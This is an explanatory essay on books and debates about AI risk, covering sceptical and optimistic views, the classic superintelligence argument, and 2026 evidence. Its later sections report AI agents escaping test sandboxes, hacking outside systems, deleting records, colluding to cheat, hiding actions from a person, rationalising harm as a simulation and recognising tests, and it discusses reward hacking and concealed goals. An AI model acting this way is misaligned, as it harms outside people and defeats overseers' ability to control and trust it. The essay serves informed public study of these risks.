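They returned to the subject in May 2026 after the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI was normal. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought the risks justified extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". So slow adoption protects workers, but it doesn't protect anyone from a hacker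 and wouldn't protect anyone from an escaped agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose trying to stop dangerous models from spreading. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they argue, and freely available models are at most months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay the spread only briefly. A single cheaper way to train models could make those restrictions ineffective. Governments would then have to control more and more research, and power would concentrate in the few companies they licensed. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to help hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They point out that the internet survived its early computer worms through better software, without limits on who could own a computer.

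Improving algorithms are a problem for MIRI's draft treaty as well, so it would also restrict research. The two sides largely agree on what control would require but disagree about whether the danger justifies it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their measures, such as encouraging open models, would be harmful if uncontrollable superintelligence were a real prospect.

### What the record to December 2026 overturns

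Bender and Hanna, who finished their book in late 2024, wrote that companies sell AI by pretending it can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". Two years later, that claim is very hard to defend if it is about what the systems can produce.

Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof either works or it doesn't. In July, Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026) reported that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials from 1939. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Sable deliberately leaves unsolved in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Software has checked every step of the proof. The philosopher Dan Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century (*The Crazy AI People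 Are Directionally Correct*, 2026).

Sceptics can still point out how much these results owe to people. Scientific American reports that the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem answers the official question, but relies on an added force that many experts had hoped to avoid. One mathematician insists that two human researchers, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, deserve the credit for the key ideas. This is a serious point about credit, but the claim that models only repeat what they have read is still wrong, since nobody had written these proofs before.

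Agents have also improved at ordinary work, and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Williams, the length of task that the best models complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Going from a one-hour task to an eight-hour one would take 21 months at the slower pace and 9 to 12 at the faster one. Marcus had written in 2022 that this kind of AI was "hitting a wall". Skilled forecasters also underestimated progress. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

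An agent that succeeds at a task only half the time may not be useful. If it has to complete five such tasks in a row, with no one correcting it, it will complete all five about 3% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor have long stressed this gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. But their 2025 essay also said that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, which is out of date.

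The most important test is whether AI can do AI research, since an intelligence explosion depends on it. Williams cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. This is the first good evidence of the feedback that Bostrom could only imagine in 2014.

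Narayanan and Kapoor's group has the best evidence on the sceptics' side. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. According to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology), the agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after weak tests on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When an automated reviewer criticised the work, they mostly added caveats.

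The sample was only two papers, and the judges knew a machine had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both limits and add that their known views could have influenced the study. The study's result is compatible with METR's, since AI may be speeding up the parts of research that can be scored clearly, such as making a program run faster, while people still choose what to study.

How much the remaining human work limits progress depends on its share of the project. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, the project goes about nine times as fast, and at 99%, about fifty times. Kapoor and Narayanan expect bottlenecks to persist, but by the same arithmetic, removing the last few could speed up progress suddenly and by a large factor.

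Narayanan and Kapoor's position has shifted a little. In 2025 they thought superintelligence was "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and saw no need to plan for a fast takeoff. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said their framework was correct unless there was some future break, such as AI that improves itself. This exception is important because Yudkowsky and Soares's more moderate allies expect exactly such a break. He added that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit called STABL to study such bottlenecks. They now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and resilience as the most neglected part. They plan to publish a book on normal technology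 in 2027.

Williams, who shares much of their outlook, thinks the remaining case for scepticism is about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than believers expect, and its effects may be less even. He knows of no argument that rules out the believers' view, so he thinks governments should take it seriously. The results in mathematics and software remove the easiest reason for ignoring the possible danger, which was that the machines couldn't do anything difficult, but they don't show that a superintelligence would be hostile.

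### What the record leaves standing

Language models have improved, but facts about a nine-year-old's family still don't predict the child's grades at fifteen. A stronger model might spot sepsis sooner from a patient's notes, but a hospital would still have to test it on its own wards, as the Michigan doctors did. A false match in a police database would do just as much harm to the person jailed because of it, even if a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The *Book Review* of *The AI Con* on the legal research site LLRX found the book neither objective nor well researched enough, but agreed with its warnings about energy use and about young workers losing the chance to learn from older ones.

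The evidence on jobs has so far supported Narayanan and Kapoor over people who expected sudden mass unemployment. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they noted that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Those figures date from before the strongest agents were widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the example of electricity to argue that a new technology's effects take years to appear, so we can't infer much from the figures about AI's later effects on jobs.

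Bender and Hanna's fears about labour don't require AI to work well, because an employer can use a poor substitute to cut pay. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over studios' plans for AI. The workers' position gets worse if the substitute is good. Better AI also worsens the problem of concentrated power, which Narayanan and Kapoor rank above extinction among the risks of normal AI. The few companies selling AI would eventually lose their customers if it didn't work, but they could become very hard for a government to refuse if it does the work of engineers and mathematicians.

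## How do optimistic books answer the warnings?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will change the world quickly, but the optimists expect it to and think the change will be mostly good. In *Superagency* (2025), Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and the writer Greg Beato argue that wide access to AI will give people more control over their lives. Ray Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) that people will merge with AI. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do with themselves if everything went well.

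Hoffman sorts opinion on AI into four camps, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Embracing AI*. Doomers want to stop AI, gloomers think it will inevitably take people's jobs, and zoomers want to develop it as fast as possible. Hoffman calls himself a bloomer, someone who would keep developing AI but slow down at times.

Two hopeful books from 2026 say less about extinction. Josh Tyrangiel's *AI for Good* reports on schools and hospitals that use AI. Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler's *We Are as Gods*, which Kirkus Reviews calls a "self-help manifesto", assumes that people now have godlike power and asks whether they can use it wisely.

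These authors have five main replies to the warnings, and most of them answer a weaker claim than extinction.

### People have panicked before

Hoffman and Beato begin their book's introduction, *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, with past fears about new technology. Critics of the printing press expected heresy and misinformation, and critics of the car complained that young men were saving up for Model Ts instead of getting married. In 1961 *Time* reported experts' fears that automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", yet American unemployment is lower now than it was then.

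Optimistic books argue that people have often wrongly predicted disaster from a new technology, and that AI is similar enough for the pattern to continue. People who warn about AI reject that comparison because AI might have goals of its own, a concern nobody had about the telephone.

Some of the old fears were also partly right. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), Hoffman himself said that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press. The trade magazine People Matters complains that Hoffman's book avoids meaningful discussion of social media, including loneliness and screen addiction. That is a serious gap in a history of technology panics, since social media is the most recent case.

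Even a record with no extinctions would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, an event that hasn't happened in *n* trials has about a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. A hundred technologies without an extinction would therefore still leave about a 1% chance of extinction from the next. Nobody could ever observe a worse record, because no one would survive an extinction. The history is a good reason to doubt warnings based only on unease, but it doesn't answer an argument about how training gives an AI the wrong goals.

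### Learning by deployment

Hoffman and Beato's main proposal is iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a product, watching what happens and correcting it. They assume that nobody can foresee most faults, that wide use exposes them, and that early faults do little enough damage for people to fix them in time.

Hoffman's example is the car. Companies sold cars first, and regulators later made them install seat belts, over the industry's objections. American deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the 1920s. But the federal government didn't require belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the first Model T. Society could survive learning that slowly because each crash killed only a few people.

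Tyrangiel's book has more recent examples, which Barrett (2026), who used to work for Tyrangiel, describes in *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence* for Lawfare. School districts with 65,000 students tried Khanmigo, a tutor built on ChatGPT. The underlying model made mistakes in elementary maths and invented sources, and correcting it produced new errors. Results in schools were mixed. At the Cleveland Clinic, deaths from sepsis fell by 40% between 2021 and 2024 after the hospital introduced an AI monitor. The clinic's leaders don't attribute the whole decline to AI, and the monitor still raises too many false alarms.

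In *AI For Good*, Chafkin (2026) found the book well observed but suggested it lacked nuance. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, doubted it would excite most readers about AI. Still, the book shows people finding faults and working around them. They could do this because the faults were visible and because a wrong answer in an algebra lesson doesn't stop the teacher from correcting later ones.

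Yudkowsky and Soares expect both conditions to fail, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would hide them until nobody could correct it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI can be dangerous without any deception, because even small improvements can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines take over their work and thinking. Each step might look like a success, with no crash to investigate, as when a company replaces its staff and earns more.

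Hoffman accepts one limit on learning by deployment. He is wary of companies publishing the weights of powerful models, because someone could retrain a model to give advice on making anthrax. Once thousands of people have copied a model, its makers can't recall it to correct the mistake. Nor could they correct a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Learning by deployment is a good answer to anyone who wants to keep chatbots off the market until they are harmless. It answers the extinction claim only if dangerous systems first cause accidents that people survive and understand. MacAskill and Collier expect this, but Yudkowsky doubts it.

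### Would rivals build it anyway?

Hoffman and Beato write that if people can create a technology, they will, and they compare worldwide coordination to herding cats that are armed and have different gods. They reason that someone will build advanced AI whatever others do, and that the result will be worse if less responsible people build it first, so responsible people should keep developing it and guide its course. Hoffman drew a similar lesson when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, telling Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that it showed why America had to stay at the forefront.

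Hoffman's argument for building first doesn't rebut the extinction claim, because nobody gains by being first if a superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it. The argument works better against the idea that one country could make itself safe by stopping alone. MIRI's researchers agree with Hoffman that it couldn't, which is why they want a treaty.

The claim that people always build what they can is also too strong. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. But cloning offers far less money and military power than AI, so this shows only that people can hold back when the incentives are modest. Suleyman takes the incentives just as seriously but still concludes that containment must be possible.

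Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives a more careful version of the worry. A pause might drive research underground or into less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security might shift it to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be sudden and more dangerous than without a pause. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent this by covering governments, chips and research as well as companies. But broader coverage increases the risk of another danger Bostrom lists, a permanent and oppressive system of control.

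### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil, who has worked at Google since 2012, has predicted since 1999 that AI will match people by 2029. He expects that in the 2030s tiny robots will travel through blood vessels into the brain and connect it to computers in the cloud. He thinks this will have multiplied human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Kurzweil's prediction that people will merge with AI would answer the extinction claim if it came true and the merged beings kept human values, because there would be no separate superintelligence to fight. But by his own dates, AI will be at least as capable as people for several years before they merge with it. Today's brain implants require surgery and do things like letting a paralysed person move a cursor. Merging also wouldn't stop someone from building a separate AI.

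If merging with AI increases intelligence a millionfold, the brain will supply only a millionth of the combined mind's intelligence. What that mind does will then depend mostly on the goals of the machine part, which someone still has to align. Yampolskiy expects the human part to drop out altogether. Kurzweil's book has a chapter on the perils of AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, but merging can't replace the alignment work he discusses there.

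### What does a year's delay cost?

Hoffman told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he could foresee a medical assistant on every smartphone that would be better than today's average family doctor and cost less than $5 an hour to run. He said the suffering until then "is all on us for not having created it as fast as possible". His premises are that AI will save lives and that the people who die during a delay count as much as the people AI might harm.

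This is a fair challenge to anyone who would delay useful medical software. But a medical assistant doesn't need to be superintelligent, and MIRI's treaty would let people keep the chatbots they have. Bostrom applies the argument to superintelligence itself. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of a population of 8.2 billion. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would save 62 million lives, while extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. Hurrying by a year would therefore save lives on average if it added less than 0.76 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

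| What superintelligence prevents | Whose lives count | Added chance of extinction that cancels the gain from one year |
|---|---|---|
| Every death | People alive today | 0.76% |
| One death in ten | People alive today | 0.076% |
| Every death | People alive today and 100 billion future people | 0.057% |
| Every death | People alive today and 10 trillion future people | 0.0006% |

The medical assumption matters, but the result depends most on whether people who haven't been born yet count. Including 10 trillion of them lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

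In his paper, Bostrom counts only the remaining years of life of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now beats never launching when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

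People could also launch superintelligence later, once it was safer. If the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at about eight months. This result depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which he uses to get 40 years of remaining life. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his figure of 170,000 a day implies. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, so fewer people would die during a short wait than his model implies. With the real death rate, his formula gives a delay of about eleven years, or closer to ten after allowing for the ageing of today's population.

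If all future people count, the best delay gets longer again. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the best delay in the same example is about 29 years. This kind of reasoning can also favour going ahead. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs AI against other dangers, and Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Hoffman makes the point informally in Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), where he says he can't think of anything except AI that could deal with pandemics much worse than COVID-19.

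When asked about Hinton's warnings, Hoffman also told Fortune (2025) that he doesn't worry much about risks on the scale of driving to the airport. A 20-mile drive in the United States has roughly a one-in-four-million chance of killing someone. A 10% chance of extinction would be about 400,000 times as high, so his rule of thumb reassures only people who already think the danger is tiny.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the surgery comparison because Bostrom never mentions consent. A company that launched a superintelligence would also be risking the lives of everyone who had said no, unlike a patient who chooses surgery. Häggström thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

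Bostrom concedes part of this. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct or that it is his overall view, but he said it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also agreed that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile. One critic objected that the paper's choice of ethical framework determines its answer in advance.

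### Why Bostrom writes about a solved world

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* assumes that people have heeded his 2014 warning, aligned superintelligence, and learned to govern themselves well, and asks what would be left for them to do. The book is written as a week of lectures by a fictional version of Bostrom, with interruptions from students and a story about a fox.

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem, because retired people manage without it. Bostrom worries more that leisure could lose its point too. People who exercise to stay fit would have no reason to if a pill worked as well, and a machine might be better than parents at bringing up their children. He suggests that people could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also remain because of ties between people.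 For example, a machine can't take your place if a friend wants a visit from you in particular.

Bostrom's book addresses a different fear, that even if superintelligence turned out well, people would have nothing worth doing. It assumes the good outcome, so it isn't evidence that the outcome is likely, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as evidence.

The 2026 paper is closer to a change of mind, but it isn't a retraction either. Häggström, who finds its conclusion abhorrent, says that Bostrom hasn't backed away from his earlier view of the risk of extinction. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the 2014 book, already records the argument that caring only about existing people favours going faster, because advanced technology might save them. Bostrom's older work mostly gave weight to all future people, which makes even very long delays worthwhile if they reduce the risk, but the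 2026 paper emphasises existing people.

He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should reach AGI quickly, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. His reason is that safety researchers will learn fastest when they can study the real system. The plan depends on their being able to do so without losing control of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares would say that humanity's one try at keeping control begins at that stage.

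### The authors' interests

Hoffman is open about his financial interests in AI. He invested in OpenAI and sat on its board until early 2023, joined Microsoft's board in 2017, co-founded Inflection with Suleyman and has backed other AI companies through the investment firm Greylock. He launched Manas AI, which develops cancer drugs, the day before *Superagency* came out. A spokesperson told Goldman that any gains from his foundation's OpenAI shares would go to philanthropy. He has since discussed leaving Microsoft's board, in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*.

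He writes that some people will dismiss his optimism as hype, and answers that he invests in AI because he believes in it. That may well be true, but his main recommendations, to release products early and avoid pauses, also benefit the companies he has invested in. His views on regulation are less predictable. In the same week of January 2025, he told Fortune that it was time to ease up on the Biden administration's regulation of technology and told the Council on Foreign Relations that Biden's executive order on AI had been "very well developed".

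Kurzweil's employer sells AI, and Diamandis has founded more than 25 companies in AI and other fields, according to Kotler and Diamandis's *Technology Solved Scarcity*. In its review of *Superagency*, Kirkus Reviews calls Hoffman and Beato's proposals "industry-friendly" and the book "largely sophomoric". The reviewer objects that Hoffman and Beato compare rules for language models to laws against robbery, as if the risks were alike.

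## How did these books change the older case about superintelligence?

The newer warnings mostly keep the four steps of the classic case that Bostrom and Russell presented to general readers, but the support for those steps has changed a great deal. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, he had to reason about machines that nobody had built, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares could write about chatbots that most of their readers had used.

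| | Classic case, 2014–2020 | Warnings since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Where goals come from | Programmers write an objective and get it wrong | Training produces drives that nobody chose |
| Route to superintelligence | A program rewrites itself | Large training runs, then AI that does AI research |
| Isolation | A machine in a sealed laboratory | Products with over a billion users, and agents with internet access |
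| Evidence | Mostly thought experiments | Also records of what models have done |
| Remedy | Research on control | Laws, treaties or a halt |

The middle column gives only what Bostrom and Russell emphasised. Bostrom also wrote about machines that learn their values, and one of Russell's examples in 2019 was real software, the social media algorithms that maximise clicks.

### From written goals to trained ones

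In the classic case, a programmer gives a machine the wrong objective. Bostrom imagined a machine that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins. His best-known machine is given the goal of making paperclips and turns the world into them. The solution in these stories seems to be writing a better objective, but Russell thought nobody could write a complete one. He proposed a machine that starts out unsure what people want and keeps learning from how they behave.

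Either idea is hard to apply to a language model. Engineers write an objective for the training software, such as a score for each answer, but the finished model steers toward whatever the training happened to strengthen. The model has no line of code where someone could correct the goal or insert Russell's uncertainty. Engineers can reward a model for asking before it acts, but the resulting model asks in situations like the ones in training, perhaps for some reason other than being unsure.

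Researchers were discussing this before Russell's book came out. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) discusses a November 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, who thought people might build AGI with existing methods without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He wrote that nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it wouldn't necessarily make the problem easier. This became more or less the standard way of thinking in the field, according to Morgan S, but general readers mostly encountered it years later.

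The shift from written to trained objectives makes the danger harder both to establish and to rule out. A critic can read a written objective and point out what would go wrong, but nobody can read a trained one. Still, training might produce an objective fairly close to what people want, since the training text is full of human examples. The dispute has therefore moved from whether anyone can write down human values to whether training instils them.

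### From rewriting code to training runs

I. J. Good originally argued that an intelligence explosion would occur because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would design better machines. Good was hopeful about this. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) points out that Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In later versions of the argument, including Yudkowsky's early essays, the machine rewrites its own code, perhaps within hours.

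A language model can't easily rewrite itself, because its abilities are in weights that a data centre took months to adjust. If each improvement needed a new three-month training run, there could be four in a year, while a program that rewrote itself every hour could go through 8,760 versions. The comparison is rough, since engineers can improve an existing model with shorter training and AI researchers may find faster methods. But there is evidence for the newer route, in which AI helps develop better AI. METR has measured faster progress at Anthropic, probably mostly because of AI's own help, and jefftk notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027.

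Some researchers still expect superintelligence to arrive by something closer to the older route. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm that is different from language models and more powerful. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) says his main worry has stayed the same since 2019. If he is right, the most dangerous system may have little in common with today's chatbots, and their behaviour is weak evidence about how it would behave.

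A treaty like MIRI's makes sense only if superintelligence needs a lot of hardware, at least for a while. Inspectors can count advanced chips and see large data centres, but they would have little chance of finding a program that improved itself on an ordinary computer.

MIRI did technical research for years before it gave priority to policy and communications in 2024. By the end of 2025, it had one team to alert the public and another to help policymakers, both working toward an international halt (MIRI, 2025). Bensinger and colleagues end their list of key points by saying that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. Chips made an international halt more practical, but MIRI turned to it largely because it doubted that researchers would solve alignment in time.

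### Nobody kept it in a box

Bostrom considered keeping a superintelligence isolated, with no internet connection and few people allowed to talk to it, but he worried that it would persuade someone to let it out. In 2002 Yudkowsky had tried this by playing the AI in two typed conversations with people who were sure they wouldn't release him, and both let him out. He never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded them.

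Companies have since connected AI to almost everything. Over a billion people use it, and customers give agents their passwords, so the newer books can skip most of the older argument about escape. Wide use also has an advantage, because millions of people may notice a fault that a few researchers in a sealed laboratory would miss.

That advantage is smaller for models that a company is still testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, one expert told CBS News that what happens inside the leading AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

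### King Midas and a model that knows what he means

Russell used the story of King Midas to explain the classic case. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, so his food turns to gold too. A machine with a badly written objective would follow it as literally as the god who granted Midas's wish.

Today's chatbots rarely make this mistake. If someone typed Midas's wish into one, it would probably ask whether his food should turn to gold too. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, give a more ordinary example, in which a friend who goes to get you coffee won't come back with raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger. They complain that no major benchmark measures whether an AI does what people mean. Still, language models fill in many unspoken conditions correctly, so the story of Midas would have to change to fit them.

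Suppose Midas's engineers train a language-model agent to run his treasury, rewarding it whenever the ledger shows more gold. During training, the agent mostly increases the total through honest trade. It also learns from the king's letters and many books exactly what he wants, which is a safe kingdom, a living daughter and food he can eat. After training, it gets more freedom and considers three plans. The figures are invented.

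| Plan | Midas's approval, out of 10 | Gold the ledger would show |
|---|---|---|
| Open a trade route | 9 | 1,000 bars |
| Sell the winter's grain | 2 | 5,000 bars |
| Write false entries | 0 | 1,000,000 bars |

The agent can predict both columns perfectly. If Midas asks which plan he would like best, it correctly answers the trade route. But if it chooses its actions by the ledger, it writes the false entries as soon as it can get away with it. An agent that chose its actions by Midas's approval would give the same answer and then open the trade route.

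An agent can understand human values well enough to predict which plans people would approve, without letting those predictions decide what it does. Engineers can test its understanding by asking questions, but to find out what it acts on, they have to watch it when its own goals favor a plan people would reject and it doesn't suspect a test. Understanding may make a badly aligned agent more dangerous, because it knows which plans people would stop and therefore what to hide from them.

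Bostrom had already distinguished between understanding what people mean and caring about it in 2014. He wrote that a machine with the goal of making people happy might understand that they didn't mean for it to put electrodes in their brains, but would care what they meant only if that helped it reach its goal. So the classic case never required a stupid machine, though the paperclip story made it easy to think it did.

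As a small example, Anthropic reports that in one of its own tests, its model Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing while running a simulated business, although it had earlier called price-fixing unethical.

Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, doubts that knowledge and goals can stay separate so easily. In the standard story, a machine masters moral philosophy better than any person in order to deceive people, yet never uses that knowledge to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't think it is obvious. He also admits that he is probably "only slightly more able to deviate" from his programming than the paperclip machine is from its own. His doubt is reasonable, but engineers can't rely on it, because they would have to know in advance that the machine would question its goal and reach a conclusion they liked.

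### Do language models weaken the classic case?

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* gives the best version of this objection. It distinguishes an AI that understands human values from a function that tells people the value of any outcome. An AI that only understands human values might lie or say nothing. If people could inspect and use such a function, they could in principle connect it to a powerful planner and get good results. The objection is that language models have brought people much closer to having this function than the older writing led readers to expect. It doesn't assume that Bostrom or Yudkowsky expected a machine that misunderstood people.

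In the Midas example, the engineers could have another model estimate how much Midas would approve of each plan, then reward the agent for estimated approval instead of gold. Companies already do something similar when they train a network to predict people's ratings. This is progress, because in 2014 no program could read an arbitrary plan and evaluate it sensibly.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence could predict what people want, and that the difficulty was making it prefer those things. His reply defends his older writing fairly well, but the engineers now have an approval model, which they lacked before.

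There are two better reasons to doubt that an approval model would be enough. First, if one plan in 10,000 is a disastrous one that the model mistakenly gives its highest score, an agent that compares ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of coming across such a plan. An agent that searches a million plans will come across about a hundred, all at the top of its list. Second, even a perfect approval model could only reward what the agent did, regardless of what the agent wanted.

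Language models expose a weakness in MIRI's comparison with evolution. In MIRI's account, squirrels got an instinct to bury nuts because evolution couldn't use a concept of winter that squirrels didn't have. But from predicting text, a language model learns a great deal about what people want before engineers train it to be helpful, so later training can use a concept the model already has. That should make it easier to get a model that acts on human values, although nobody knows how much easier. MIRI can answer that training will still favour approval over real help wherever approval scores better.

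### A year of new evidence

The main example in *If Anyone Builds It* of an AI going beyond its instructions was o1 starting a broken server during a security test. On 16 September 2026, the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky and Soares published *One Year Closer*, a retrospective written with Duncan Sabien that lists much more serious cases. They write that Anthropic's Mythos had reached the hacking ability of a nation state by March. In May, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI, and in July they hacked other companies.

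The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reportedly said that swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tasks and get resources, chose leaders, and investigated their own mortality. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) also reported that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack on Hugging Face.

These events make parts of the Sable story, especially the cooperation between copies, look less like science fiction. But in that story nobody sees a weaker system try to escape and fail. In 2026 people saw several such failed attempts, as Collier and MacAskill would have expected. Whether such warnings help depends on who hears them. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that OpenAI admitted what had happened only at the end of July, and that in August it turned out to be much worse than the company had implied.

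Soares hasn't become more hopeful. In October he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at over 50%, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic's four cases are useful because the company published a detailed analysis of how the models reasoned. In each case, Claude's task was to break into a fictional target as a security exercise and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

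| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept saying it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised it wasn't and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack |
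| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic hasn't analysed this in depth |

Anthropic first reported three of the cases on 30 July and treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Recorded behaviour is better evidence than a thought experiment, but people still have to interpret it.

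Anthropic restarted the models partway through and changed what they saw. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Mythos 5 behaved more like a person who wants to finish a job and finds reasons why it must be all right than like the machines in the older stories, which understand the situation perfectly and don't care. It also looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed, a small case of instrumental convergence.

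Some of the evidence is reassuring. In these four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to hide what the model had done, no cooperation between agents, and no goal beyond the exercise. It searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. These findings count against the idea that its models were already pursuing secret plans of their own, but they don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to hide such plans until it can win.

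The finding of no concealment also doesn't cover the separate British test, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Christiano, the model hid its actions from a person who got in its way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. Both sets of tests switched off safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

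In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably helped. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests. If they recognised the tests, the fall from 80% to 30% overstates the progress. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, called severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown "very unlikely" in its models, but listed the problem of models recognising tests among its limitations.

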